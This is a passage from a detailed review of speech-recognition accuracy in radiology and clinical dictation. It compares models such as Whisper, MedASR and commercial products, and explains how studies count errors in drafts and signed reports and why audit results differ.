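Newer recognisers, called end-to-end models, replace the three components with a single neural network trained on recordings paired with transcripts. The network learns from the transcripts which words tend to go together, so it still combines sound with context, but it has no separate P(W) that an engineer could inspect or swap for a radiology version.

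Whisper generates text one word fragment at a time. Each fragment depends on the audio and the text so far, so the network partly acts as its own language model, and an early mistake can affect later fragments.

MedASR uses a different method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For every 40 milliseconds of audio, the network gives a probability to each of 512 symbols, most of them word fragments. One symbol is a blank that means "nothing new here". The software merges repeats and removes blanks, so that "n, n, blank, o" and "n, o, o, blank" both become "no". The probability of a text is the sum over all the sequences, or alignments, that reduce to it:

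P(text | sound) = sum of P(alignment | sound)

A CTC model predicts the symbol at each moment from the audio, without using the symbols it chose earlier. It therefore gets less help from context than Whisper does, but it is also less likely to be led into errors by its own previous words.

Whisper processes audio 30 seconds at a time, but one in ten radiology dictations in Google's collection lasted more than 148 seconds, and one in a hundred lasted more than six minutes. Wu and colleagues describe a failure called drift, in which a model gradually loses its place in a long recording and may then repeat a phrase many times or skip a long passage. To counter this, they run MedASR on 20-second windows that overlap by two seconds. They average the results where the windows overlap, giving less weight to the edges of each window, where the model has little context on one side.

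They say this eliminated both drift and invented text. Their evidence is that the word error rate stayed stable when they changed the spacing of the windows. They did not separately count skipped passages or invented phrases, which a low average error rate could hide.

Harrington and colleagues used a version of Whisper whose developers claimed to have greatly reduced invented text. In recordings of about five minutes, it left out one stretch of 11 seconds, around 50 words, and wrote a 15-word passage twice. In 69 cases the researchers could not make out what a speaker had said. The software wrote something in 57 of these and left the passage out in the other 12, without marking the gap. A radiologist can describe a whole organ in 50 words, and a report missing that description can look as if the radiologist had nothing to say about the organ.

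Whisper also invents text. In the dental test, 57 of its 200 transcripts contained words that nobody had said. Some were easy to spot, such as "Thank you for watching! Subscribe to our channel!", which presumably came from videos in the training data. Others described tooth restorations or missing teeth in language that fitted the record. Only one of the other nine systems invented anything, and it did so once. OpenAI's newer GPT-4o Transcribe did not invent any text.

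Users can reduce the problem. In *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System*, Dhiman, Haque and colleagues (2026) describe a system intended for transcribing breast cancer meetings with Whisper Large-v3. They shortened silences of more than five seconds before transcription and adjusted the model's settings to the noise level. On artificially degraded recordings of synthetic voices, its word error rate came within 0.58 percentage points of that of Amazon's commercial medical recogniser. Radiologists can get much the same effect as shortening the silences by pausing the recording while they look at the scan.

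### What MedASR's results show

The most detailed public figures for current recognisers on radiology dictation come from MedASR, a small model with 105 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Hospitals can run it on their own computers, so recordings do not leave the building. Google trained it first on audiobooks whose transcripts keep capitals and punctuation, then on more than 4,500 hours of doctors' dictation with identifying details removed, including 944 hours from 573 radiology speakers.

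Wu and colleagues compared it with Whisper Large-v3 and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used Google's own radiology dictations and Eye Gaze, a public set of chest X-ray dictations recorded with eye tracking.

| Word error rate | Google's radiology dictations | Eye Gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large-v3 | 25.3% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.0% | 5.9% |
| MedASR | 5.4% | 6.0% |
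| MedASR with added language model | 4.6% | 5.2% |

On Google's dictations, MedASR made about half as many errors as Gemini and about a fifth as many as Whisper. MedASR's training data came from the same collection as those recordings. It didn't include the test speakers, but its transcripts probably had conventions and phrasing similar to those in the test.

The Eye Gaze column suggests that this helped. Whisper and Gemini both did far better there than on Google's recordings, while MedASR did slightly worse and beat Gemini only when the researchers added a language model. Overall, the results indicate that a small, free model can match a much larger general one on radiology dictation, but it is probably not twice as accurate outside Google's data.

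The added language model estimates the probability of each word fragment from the five before it. Adding it removed about 15% of the errors on Google's recordings and 13% on Eye Gaze, so a separate P(W) still improves an end-to-end model, at least one built on CTC.

These rates leave out some mistakes that a radiologist would have to correct. Before scoring, Wu and colleagues removed capitals, punctuation, filler words and spoken commands such as "new paragraph", and standardised how units and small numbers were written. This avoided penalising models for formatting differences, but it also meant that a misplaced full stop or a "comma" written out as a word did not count as an error. Even with these allowances, an error rate of 4.6% means about 23 errors in a 500-word report before the radiologist edits it.

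In an outside test, Behling (2026), in *MedWER*, ran MedASR without an added language model on accented English containing many drug names. Its word error rate was 17.9%, against 23.0% for a small version of Whisper. The gap was wider on medical terms alone, at 18.6% against 30.8%. On mock conversations between doctors and patients, however, MedASR's overall rate rose to 42.8%, more than twice the small Whisper's 19.1%. Neither set contains radiology dictation, but the results suggest that MedASR's accuracy depends on how closely the speech resembles its training data. A radiologist with an unfamiliar accent or a conversational style of dictation might see an error rate much higher than 5%.

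### Newer models and commercial products

Most radiologists use commercial systems, which are harder for outsiders to examine. Wu and colleagues complain that this closed market keeps researchers from checking the models for bias. The dental test by O'Kane and colleagues is useful because it compared two Nuance products with newer models on the same recordings. Narrators read aloud 200 orthodontic records, totalling 43,408 words, and the researchers ran each system as supplied, with no extra training.

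| System | Median word error rate, all words | Median word error rate, clinical terms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe, corrected by GPT-4o | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| Heidi Health | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Whisper Large v2 | 11.0% | 16.1% |
| Google Medical | 11.0% | 23.4% |
| Amazon Medical Transcribe | 12.3% | 23.4% |
| Dragon Medical One (Nuance) | 24.1% | 29.9% |
| Dragon Professional Anywhere (Nuance) | 33.9% | 48.7% |

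Accuracy varies widely among products on sale at the same time. Dragon Medical One, which Nuance trained on healthcare terms, made nearly five times as many errors as GPT-4o Transcribe. It would probably do better on radiology than on orthodontics, where almost every system got even common product names wrong, and a regular user can adapt it. Still, current software is not necessarily accurate, and a hospital may be using a recogniser that is much less accurate than the best available.

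O'Kane and colleagues also counted errors that changed the clinical meaning without looking wrong. Dragon Medical One made 353 of them on clean recordings and 567 with background noise, while GPT-4o Transcribe with correction made 4 and 10, respectively. These hidden errors were also a smaller share of the corrected system's mistakes than of any other's. This suggests that better language models remove hidden errors as well as harmless nonsense, and it is the best evidence here that technology is solving the problem. However, the narrators read prepared scripts, so they did not have to compose sentences while studying images.

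With correction, 2% of the clean transcripts still had at least one hidden error. At that rate, a department issuing 100,000 reports a year would have 2,000 such drafts before radiologists read them.

The Welsh study is closer to ordinary radiology. Its ten radiologists reported 150 real, anonymised scans, nearly all plain X-rays, in a replica of their usual reporting room. Clark and colleagues attributed 115 errors to the software and 110 to the radiologists, who sometimes forgot to start the recording or paused mid-word. The software's errors ranged from 4 in one half-hour session to 42 in another. A single average would hide this variation, which could reasonably lead one radiologist to think the software poor while another was satisfied. The study did not calculate a word error rate, so its results cannot be compared with MedASR's.

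Other recent tests use speech that is further from dictation. *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext* (2026) used German conversations about patients' medical histories and ranked AssemblyAI Universal and Mistral's Voxtral highest. In *MedSpeak*, Song, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) reported a word error rate of 2.99% on medical exam questions after a language model corrected the output of a small Whisper model. A computer voice read the questions, without a human speaker's hesitations or slurred vowels, so that figure is a poor guide to accuracy on a tired radiologist's dictation.

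### Systems that rewrite the dictation or draft the report

Some 2026 products do more than transcribe. Mosaic Reporting, from a subsidiary of the large American practice group Radiology Partners, organises findings into a structured report as radiologists dictate naturally. According to Imaging Technology News' *Mosaic Clinical Technologies Introduces AI-Native Reporting Platform Built for Radiology Workflows* (2026), the company says thousands of radiologists already have it and that its models are faster and more accurate than those of third parties. These are a vendor's statements, and they don't show how often the finished text differs from what the radiologist meant.

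Rewriting the recognised text can turn a nonsense error into a plausible one. A plain recogniser may transcribe "atelectasis" as "8 Electricians", which the radiologist can see is wrong. A system that rewrites the sentence may recover the right word, or it may produce a fluent sentence about something else. Rewriting also makes proofreading harder, because the text no longer follows the radiologist's own words and a sentence that looks unfamiliar may be correct.

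The study by Jiang and colleagues shows how a small recognition error can pass into such a text. Whisper transcribed each consultation, a large language model turned the transcript into a structured note, and a second model graded the note against facts that doctors had checked. It rated 13.6% of the notes unsafe even with clean audio. Mild steady noise doubled that share to 27.2%, although it raised the word error rate by only 0.7 percentage points. These rates should not apply directly to radiology tools that tidy up dictated sentences, because a note-writing model has to select and interpret more.

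Aidoc's First Read drafts the report from the image. In November 2026 the company released results from more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Specialist radiologists reviewed the reports without knowing which were made with the software. They found discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports made with First Read and 4.4% of those made without it. For chest X-rays the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). The company calls the study preliminary, and the product is still investigational.

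Those figures mainly concern how well radiologists read the scans. A missing "no" could also have counted as a discrepancy, since the report would then contradict the image, but the published percentages do not separate misread scans from wrong words. A draft made from the image can describe a fracture that is not there or leave out one that is. The radiologist has to check the draft against the scan because there is no dictation to remember. If the radiologist corrects the draft by voice, the recogniser can still mishear the correction.

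## How the errors are counted, and why studies disagree

The largest systematic review of speech recognition in clinical documentation covers 122 articles published between 1990 and 2018. Its studies found errors in 4.8% to 71% of documents, and word error rates from 7.4% to 38.7%. Recognisers vary in quality, but a single recogniser could produce nearly the whole range of percentages of documents with errors, depending on what the researchers count. Zhou notes in *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents*, the final report of the project behind the review, that most error studies gave a word error rate, a share of documents with errors or an average number of errors per document, but rarely all three.

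*Risks and benefits of speech recognition for clinical documentation* (Hodgson and Coiera, 2015) reviewed 23 usable articles, most of which compared speech recognition with typed dictation in radiology, and reported that the studies differed widely. Johnson and colleagues summarised the 14 studies they reviewed in words because differences between the studies made the numbers hard to combine.

### Raw draft or signed report

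A recogniser's draft contains all the software's mistakes, but editing removes some of them before the report is signed. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, by Li Zhou and colleagues (2018), measured the errors at each stage in 217 notes by 144 physicians at two American hospital groups, in Boston and Colorado. Both groups had transcriptionists correct the drafts before the doctors signed them. The notes were discharge summaries, operation notes and office notes, not radiology reports.

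For each note, a pharmacy or medical student played the recording repeatedly, at different speeds, and typed what the doctor had said. If part of a recording was inaudible, the team checked the patient's record, such as the medication list. Two annotators compared this transcript with the note at each stage, and two practising physicians decided which errors were clinically significant.

| | Recogniser's draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed note |
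|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average errors per note | 37.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Notes with any error | 96.3% | 58.1% | 42.4% |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

A writer could accurately cite this study as finding errors in 96% of the notes, or errors that mattered in 8%. Transcriptionists removed most of the errors, cutting the total from 8,161 to 461, and the doctors then reduced it to 328. The figures for signed notes are therefore a poor guide to self-edited radiology reports, which no transcriptionist has corrected.

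The stage at which errors are counted can reverse a comparison. Zhou and colleagues compared their unedited dictated drafts, which had 7.4 errors per 100 words, with typed notes from an earlier study of theirs, which had 0.45. The drafts had 16 times the error rate of the typed notes, but the signed dictated notes, at 0.3, had fewer errors than the typed ones. Vosshenrich and colleagues also cite 7.4% as an overall error rate without naming the stage, so a reader could easily take it for the rate in finished documents, which was about 25 times lower.

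### Share of words or share of reports

The Joint Commission cites three of these figures close together: 1.3 errors per emergency-department note, 7.4 errors per 100 words in unedited drafts, and 4 errors per 1,000 words after a transcriptionist's review. Zhou's notes averaged about 500 words, so the last two rates amount to roughly 38 and 2 errors per note.

Some authors confuse the units. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* gives "word error rates" of 7.4% for dictated notes, 71% for emergency notes and 97 to 98% for nursing notes. The 71% is the share of emergency notes with at least one error. The nursing figures match those in *Evaluation and comparison of errors on nursing notes* (Peivandi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2022), in which 70 nurses in Iran dictated admission notes to two Persian-language recognisers. The software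 got 96.4% and 97.5% of the words right, so its word error rates were roughly 4% and 2.5%, lower than the 7.4% given for dictated notes. But the notes averaged 6.8 errors with one program and 4.6 with the other, and nearly every note had at least one.

A short calculation links the two kinds of figure. MedASR, with its added language model, had a word error rate of 4.6% on Google's radiology dictations. At that rate a 200-word report contains about 9 wrong words. If the radiologist catches 95% of them, 0.46 remain on average. That does not mean that 46% of reports contain an error, because some contain two or more. If errors fall independently, each word has a 0.046 × 0.05 = 0.0023 chance of being wrong in the signed report. The chance that all 200 words are right is 0.9977 multiplied by itself 200 times, or 63%, so about 37% of reports keep at least one error. In general:

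Report error rate = 1 − (1 − w × (1 − c))ⁿ

Here w is the word error rate, c is the share of errors that editing removes, and n is the number of words in the report. In the table, w is fixed at 4.6%, while c and n vary.

| Errors caught in editing | 50-word report | 200-word report | 500-word report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21% | 60% | 90% |
| 95% | 11% | 37% | 68% |
| 99% | 2% | 9% | 21% |

With the same recogniser, report error rates vary from 2% to 90%, a wider range than the systematic review found across all its studies. A department may have a low rate because of good software, careful radiologists or many short X-ray reports.

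The assumption that errors occur independently sometimes holds. Peivandi and colleagues asked the nurses to correct their notes, and with one program the nurses removed about 95% of the errors, leaving 25 in 70 notes. If those 25 errors were independent, they would affect about 30% of the notes, and they actually affected 29%. The nurses knew that researchers would check their corrections, so a busy radiologist may remove a smaller share of errors.

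The assumption that errors occur independently fits Zhou's signed notes much less well. With an average of 1.5 errors per note, independent errors would have affected 78% of the notes, but only 42% had any. The emergency notes averaged slightly fewer errors, 1.3, yet 71% contained at least one. The errors in Zhou's sample were concentrated in fewer notes, perhaps because some doctors barely read what they signed. Sixteen signed notes still contained the question marks and blank that a transcriptionist leaves for an unintelligible word. If radiology errors cluster similarly, fewer than 37% of reports would contain one, but those reports would often contain several.

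### Which errors count as serious

Zhou's physicians called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care. They included indirect effects, such as a billing mistake or a weaker position in a lawsuit. Du Toit and colleagues counted any error that might be unclear to the treating doctor or affect the patient's management. This includes nonsense phrases, even when nobody would act on them. In that study, three senior radiologists classified the errors by consensus, and the researchers acknowledge that no clear guidelines exist and that other radiologists might have decided differently. Zhou's two physicians agreed on 85.7% of the errors used to test their consistency.

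A stricter definition of an error makes the problem look smaller. In the signed notes Zhou studied, 6.4% of the errors were clinically significant. If the same share applied to 200-word radiology reports like the one above, about 3% of reports would contain a significant error, compared with 37% containing any error.

These percentages also need a clear denominator. The Joint Commission reports that 15% of the *errors* in the emergency notes were clinically significant, while the scoping review reports that 15% of *notes* contained a critical error. The share of errors that are clinically significant can also rise while such errors become rarer. After transcriptionists corrected Zhou's notes, that share rose from 5.7% to 8.9%, although the number of clinically significant errors fell from 468 to 41, because the transcriptionists had removed a larger proportion of the trivial errors than of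 the serious ones.

### Reviewers who have only the text

At Tygerberg, a single observer read the reports and marked the errors. This is a practical way to audit a department, but it can miss errors that leave a plausible sentence. A reader can spot "facial Miami", which Zhou's final report gives as a recogniser's version of "facial hypomimia" (reduced facial expression). The same report has "She is on lasix" where the doctor said "lithium". Lasix is a real drug, so only a reader who noticed that the patient had bipolar disorder would have reason to doubt the sentence.

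Some errors leave no clue in the document. In one of Zhou's drafts, "Inadequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia" became "Adequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia", which means the doctors had looked well enough to rule out a tumour. In another note, the doctor prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours "PRN" (only as needed). The recogniser dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it. The signed note reads like an order for regular doses, and the researchers could identify the error because they had the recording.

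Zhou's counts suggest that editors, too, are more likely to overlook a missing word than a nonsense phrase. The drafts contained 574 nonsense errors and the signed notes 12, or about 2% as many. For omissions the numbers were 2,829 and 133, or nearly 5%. These percentages are only approximate survival rates, because transcriptionists introduced some errors of their own. Omissions made up 41% of the errors in the signed notes, but only 14% in the Melbourne audit of finished radiology reports. This is the pattern to expect if auditors overlook missing words, though the comparison is loose because the documents and workflows differed.

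Auditing reports without the recordings can distort trends as well as totals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a department's reports contain 100 nonsense errors and 100 plausible ones, and that an auditor without recordings finds 90 of the nonsense errors and 10 of the plausible ones, for a total of 100. New software then halves the nonsense errors and leaves the plausible ones unchanged. The auditor now finds 55 errors (45 nonsense and 10 plausible), a fall of 45%, but the true total has fallen only 25%, from 200 to 150. Such audits would exaggerate the improvement from a better language model if, as the decoding rule suggests, the model removes nonsense errors first.

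Annotators miss fewer errors when they can check the recording, but they still miss some. When Zhou's two annotators marked the same 33 notes, each overlooked about 22% of the errors the other found. Of the 158 errors that only one annotator noticed, most were small changes to everyday words, but 32 involved clinical information. A study with one annotator would have missed some of those.

### Software error or speaker error

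A reviewer who has only the text often cannot tell whether the speaker or the software made a mistake, as with "the left right finger". Counting every such error against the recogniser overstates how many errors better software could fix.

A recording shows which word the doctor said, but it can still be unclear whether the doctor or the software was responsible for an error. Zhou's annotators attributed 18% of the draft errors to speakers mispronouncing a word or failing to articulate it. In their example, "to find a homeopathic provider" became "defined homeopathic provider". The doctor spoke indistinctly, but a better recogniser might have used the context to get the phrase right.

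Comparing text with a recording misses errors the radiologist makes while speaking. If the radiologist says "left" by mistake and the recogniser writes "left", the word counts as correct, and only a check against the images would reveal the error. A program that simply compared the signed text with the dictation would also count deliberate edits as errors. Doctors added information to 27% of the notes in Zhou's study before signing and deleted some from 17%, so the annotators recorded these edits separately.

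An error count is accurate only if the reference text matches what the speaker said. Suominen, Liyuan Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Benchmarking Clinical Speech Recognition and Information Extraction*, had a nurse read 100 handover notes aloud, and scored Nuance's Dragon Medical against the notes she had written beforehand. It matched 72.5% of the words. The other 27.5% overstates the software's errors, because the nurse had written "yrs", "am" and "K" but said "years", "this morning" and "potassium", and the software used American spellings where she had used Australian ones. Nearly a fifth of the substituted words sounded exactly like the correct ones.

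### Measures that weight medical terms

Word error rate weights "the" and "pneumothorax" equally. In a set of mock consultations Behling used, medical terms made up 2.7% of the words, so a recogniser could get all of them wrong and add less than three percentage points to its error rate.

Behling's MedWER scores those terms separately, using a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. The program puts the reference and the recogniser's text into a standard format, deletes every word that is not part of a listed term, and calculates a word error rate on what is left. It treats a term of several words as one unit, so transcribing "insulin glargine" as "insulin lispro" counts as fully wrong even though "insulin" is right.

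Most similar measures use a language-processing model to pick out the medical terms, so updating that model can change the score. A fixed list avoids this, but the error rate still depends heavily on which terms are chosen. On the same MedASR transcripts of accented English, the medical error rate was 18.6% with Behling's list and 28.5% with terms chosen by a model. The ranking of systems was more stable, and neither method reversed an ordering that the other supported.

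The omissions from the list are serious for radiology. Suppose the radiologist says "small left pleural effusion no pneumothorax" and the recogniser writes "small right pleural effusion pneumothorax". If the list contains "pleural effusion" and "pneumothorax" but not "left", "right" or "no", both texts reduce to the same two terms. The medical error rate is zero, although the report now puts the fluid on the wrong side and describes a collapsed lung the patient does not have. Behling also excluded bare numbers, because they would match any number, so a 5 mm nodule transcribed as 15 mm would not count. About two-thirds of the source entries are drugs, which matter less in radiology reports than anatomy and measurements. Behling's company sells a medical dictation product and evaluates it with this tool.

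In Zhou's final report, ten physicians dictated fictional notes and corrected them. The 26 recogniser errors they missed all involved non-medical words, including pronouns, articles and negations. Of the 37 they corrected, 8 involved medical terms. The sample is small, but it is another reason for caution about measures restricted to medical terms, which may concentrate on the errors doctors are most likely to notice.

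Jiang and colleagues measure negation errors directly, as the share of consultations with at least one. This would detect a lost "no", but it counts a transcript with five reversed findings the same as one with a single reversal, and longer transcripts are more likely to contain an error.

Other researchers compare the overall meaning of two texts, using software that turns each into a set of numbers. *WER is Unaware* (2025) warns that the resulting scores may not separate clinically consequential errors from harmless ones. For example, the software may rate two reports as nearly identical when they differ only by a "no".

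The scoping review recommends separate counts of errors in negation, in left versus right, in drug names and in numbers. Zhou's study counts errors in drug names and numbers, but not in negation or in left versus right. Its annotators put common short words in a single category, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have hidden how often negations went wrong. They had recordings of all 217 notes, but their published results do not give the number of times the software dropped a "no".

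## How often signed reports contain errors

Depending on the hospital, auditors have found errors in 5% to 37% of signed reports made with speech recognition. Errors that could mislead a doctor are rarer. Most auditors found them in 2% to 10% of reports, but in two audits of complex cases, in Michigan and Toronto, the rate was above 20%. The auditors read the finished text without comparing it with recordings, so they probably missed many errors that left a plausible sentence, such as a missing "no".

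### Speech recognition compared with typing

Aberdeen Royal Infirmary in Scotland began using speech recognition in 2001, and doctors there complained that reports contained more and more errors. According to AuntMinnie, a radiologist in McGurk's team then read 1,887 reports from a single week in May 2002. The radiologist found errors in 56 of the 1,160 speech-recognition reports (4.8%) and 15 of the 727 typed ones (2.1%). Three radiologists who assessed the errors thought none would have changed a patient's treatment, but the meaning was unclear in 37 reports, as in "the liver is empty-handed dense".

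In *Error rates in breast imaging reports* (2011), Basma, Lord and Jacks found a much larger gap in Toronto. Their 615 reports covered complex cases that specialists discussed at team meetings. They defined major errors as those that affected a reader's understanding or the patient's care, such as a wrong unit of measurement. At least one appeared in 70 of 308 speech-recognition reports (23%) and 12 of 307 typed ones (4%). The definition was fairly broad, since 11 of the 85 major errors in the speech-recognition reports were punctuation mistakes and 7 involved verb tenses or plurals.

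News reports describe this one result in two ways. Medical Xpress' *Error rate higher in breast imaging reports generated by automatic speech recognition* (2011) says that speech-recognition reports were nearly six times more likely to contain a major error, while AuntMinnieEurope says eight times. The lower figure is the ratio of the two percentages:

(70 / 308) / (12 / 307) = 5.8

The higher figure is probably an odds ratio. The odds of a major error are the number of reports with one divided by the number without, which gives:

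(70 / 238) / (12 / 295) = 7.2

Adjusting for differences such as the type of scan could raise the odds ratio from 7.2 to about 8. The odds ratio for the group with more errors is always higher than the ratio of the percentages, and the gap widens as errors become more frequent. "Nearly six times" therefore better describes how much more often a doctor would encounter a major error.

At Tygerberg Hospital in Cape Town, du Toit and colleagues examined the first 300 speech-recognition reports and the first 300 typed reports from March 2010, when speech recognition had been in full use for six weeks. Errors appeared in 77 of the speech-recognition reports (25.6%) and 28 of the typed ones (9.3%). Clinically significant errors appeared in 29 speech-recognition reports (9.6%) and 7 typed ones (2.3%). Four years later, 24.3% of a new batch of 300 speech-recognition reports contained errors and 6%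 contained clinically significant ones. The fall from 9.6% to 6% was not statistically significant.

Strahan and Schneider-Kolsky (2010), in *Voice recognition versus transcriptionist*, compared 50 speech-recognition and 50 typed MRI reports from each of two radiologists.

| Reports | Errors counted | Speech recognition | Typed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen, 2002 | Any | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3 |
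| Toronto, 2009–10 | Major | 23% | 4% | 5.8 |
| Tygerberg, 2010 | Any | 25.6% | 9.3% | 2.8 |
| Tygerberg, 2010 | Clinically significant | 9.6% | 2.3% | 4.1 |
| MRI, one radiologist | Typographical | 42% | 6% | 7.0 |
| MRI, another radiologist | Typographical | 30% | 8% | 3.8 |

Speech recognition did worse in every comparison, but nobody randomly assigned reports to a method. Doctors at Tygerberg chose their own method, and only 11 of the 33 speakers in Toronto used both. Different speakers or harder cases could explain part of those gaps. They are less likely to explain the gap in the MRI reports, because each radiologist used both methods for the same type of scan.

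A second person, the typist, had worked on every typed report, so these comparisons measure the effect of removing the typist as well as the recogniser's mistakes. John Floyd's practice in Iowa reported the opposite result, but it counted only errors that someone had noticed and corrected.

### Wrong words in the Tygerberg reports

Du Toit and colleagues published 15 of the substitutions they found, with the words the radiologists had intended.

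| In the report | Intended | What the intended words mean |
|---|---|---|
| Speculation | Spiculation | A spiky outline, often a sign of cancer |
| Severe carcinoma | Liver carcinoma | Cancer of the liver |
| Dense fracture | Dens fracture | A break in a peg of bone near the top of the neck |
| Transaction | Transection | A cut right through something, such as a blood vessel |
| See 5/6 | C 5/6 | The level of the fifth and sixth neck vertebrae |
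| ETT in situ, appears no | ETT in situ, appears low | A breathing tube that seems to sit too far down |
| No boy metastases | No bony metastases | No spread of cancer to the bones |
| Lesions are collections | Lesions or collections | Abnormal areas or pockets of fluid |
| Airspace dislocation | Airspace opacification | Lung that looks white because something has replaced the air |
| Femoral focus | Femoral artery | The main artery of the thigh |
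| Raising cisterns | Basal cisterns | Fluid-filled spaces beneath the brain |
| Cardiothymic | Caudothalamic | Relating to two neighbouring structures deep in the brain |
| Brick areas | A Bricker's | An operation that drains urine through a piece of bowel |
| Into plate sclerosis | End-plate sclerosis | Hardening of the bone next to a spinal disc |
| Impression is made | Comparison is made | A comparison, usually with an earlier scan |

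Some of these errors, such as "no boy metastases", would only amuse a reader. "Dense fracture" is more dangerous, because a doctor who doesn't think of the dens could read "dense" as describing the bone and miss a broken neck. "Appears no" is obviously wrong, but the doctor still can't tell whether the breathing tube needs moving.

The list probably makes the errors look easier to spot than they are, because the observer had only the finished text and could list only words that looked wrong.

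### Audits of speech recognition alone

In the largest audit, 13 transcriptionists at the Mayo Clinic proofread a random 5% of each radiologist's signed reports every month from January 2011 to April 2014. Ringler and colleagues report that 20,759 of the 213,977 reports (9.7%) contained errors and 3,992 (1.9%) contained "material" ones. Spelling mistakes probably came from typing rather than speech recognition, and only about 5% of reports contained any other kind of error.

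The 1.9% figure for material errors is closer to a count of confusing passages than of dangerous ones. In the study's summary, material errors are those believed to alter the interpretation of the report, but in the methods section they are those that left the transcriptionist unable to readily determine the intended meaning. Under the second definition, a report that says "pneumothorax" where the radiologist said "no pneumothorax" has no material error, because its meaning seems clear.

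Ronald Dolin reviewed 395 reports that 41 senior radiologists at Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia had dictated and signed in early 2006. He found 239 errors in 146 reports (37%). He classed 40 of the errors (17%) as significant, so at most 10% of the reports had a significant error. AuntMinnie's *Speech recognition technology shows double-digit error rate* says that almost one report in five had one, but 17% is the share of errors, not of reports. Dolin alone decided which errors were significant, and some of his audience objected that he had counted too few.

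Pezzullo, Tung and colleagues (2007), in *Voice Recognition Dictation*, counted errors before and after radiologists signed the reports. Before signing, 90% of speech-recognition reports contained errors, with an average of 5.1 per case. After signing, 35% still contained errors. By comparison, 10% of typed reports contained errors.

At the University of Michigan, Leslie Quint reviewed 256 CT reports alongside the scans. Most of the reports were on patients with known or suspected lung or oesophageal cancer. She counted only errors that could convey incorrect or confusing information, and found them in 59 reports. AuntMinnie gives the rate as 22%, but 59 out of 256 is 23%.

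Du Toit and colleagues found a clinically significant error rate of 9.6% at Tygerberg, less than half the rate of significant or major errors in Michigan or Toronto. The difference in cases may explain this, because Tygerberg's sample included plain X-rays, while Michigan's consisted entirely of CT scans. Du Toit and colleagues call their rate of 25.6% comparable with the Michigan and Toronto results, but that rate also includes trivial errors.

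Cork University Hospital in Ireland investigated its reports after cancer specialists queried some of them. Some gave a tumour's size in centimetres when the scan suggested millimetres. Maria Twomey and her colleagues checked 350 randomly chosen CT reports on cancer patients from June 2008 to December 2011. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Error rate analysis proves vital to improve speech recognition*, 12% contained errors and 3% contained errors that could significantly alter a patient's care.

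Most of the serious errors in Cork were missing words. One report described "significant lymphadenopathy" in the pelvis when the radiologist had said there was none. Mix-ups between millimetres and centimetres were the next most common type. In Toronto, by contrast, few of the major errors involved a missing or added "no".

Cork and Tygerberg both used Philips SpeechMagic 6.1. Yet errors appeared in 12% of Cork's reports and about 25% of Tygerberg's, even though Cork's sample was all CT reports, which usually contain more errors than X-ray reports. Because the software was the same, most of that gap must come from differences in editing, speakers or how strict the auditors were.

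The table also includes Chang and colleagues' Melbourne audit and the Irish review of 378 reports that Brady cites.

| Reports | Number | With any error | With a serious error | What counted as serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen, 2002 | 1,160 | 4.8% | None | Would change the patient's management |
| Thomas Jefferson, 2006 | 395 | 37% | At most 10% | Altered or obscured the meaning of the sentence |
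| Michigan, 2006–08 | 256 | Not counted | 23% | Could convey incorrect or confusing information |
| Melbourne X-rays, 2008 | 379 | 11% | At most 2% | Nonsense phrase |
| Melbourne, other scans, 2008 | 631 | 36% | At most 5% | Nonsense phrase |
| Cork, 2008–11 | 350 | 12% | 3% | Could significantly alter care |
| Toronto, 2009–10 | 308 | At least 23% | 23% | Affected understanding or care |
| Tygerberg, 2010 | 300 | 25.6% | 9.6% | Could be unclear or affect care |
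| Mayo Clinic, 2011–14 | 213,977 | 9.7% | 1.9% | Proofreader could not readily tell the meaning |
| Ireland, published 2016 | 378 | 18% | About 4% | "Significant" or "very significant" |

Du Toit and colleagues recommend 95% accuracy as the standard for transcription. If that means 95% of reports should contain no errors, Aberdeen's is the only speech-recognition result in the table that meets the standard, and Tygerberg's typed reports also fall short of it.

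### Type of scan and length of report

CT and MRI reports contain more errors than X-ray reports in almost every audit that separates them. At University Hospital North Staffordshire in England, there were 41 errors in 130 MRI reports, 74 in 321 CT reports, 11 in 153 X-ray reports and one in 83 ultrasound reports, according to AuntMinnieEurope. In Toronto, 35% of breast MRI reports made with speech recognition had a major error, compared with 15% of mammography reports. At the Mayo Clinic, a CT, MRI or similar report was 3.4 times as likely to contain an error as an X-ray report.

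The size of the gap in Melbourne is uncertain. The published summary says that 11% of X-ray reports and 36% of other reports had errors, but Health Imaging's *JDI* quotes the researchers as giving 6% for X-rays.

Length seems to explain most of the difference. Anabel Scaranelo, one of the Toronto researchers, told Medical Xpress that MRI reports are more complex and contain more description. In the Irish review of 378 reports, those with up to five sentences averaged 0.09 errors, while those with more than 25 averaged 1.23. Errors per sentence differed much less between types of scan, at 0.040 in CT reports and 0.030 in X-ray reports.

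At those rates, a 25-sentence CT report would average one error and a five-sentence X-ray report 0.15, nearly a sevenfold difference. Most of the difference comes from length, since the CT report has five times as many sentences but only 1.3 times as many errors per sentence. A department that did more CT and fewer X-rays each year would therefore average more errors per report, even if its software and its radiologists' editing stayed just as good.

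Some short reports also have high error rates. *Skeletal development of the hand and wrist* found 11 typing or speech-recognition errors in 48 reports on X-rays taken to estimate a child's bone age. That is 23%, but with so few reports the true rate could be between 12% and 37%.

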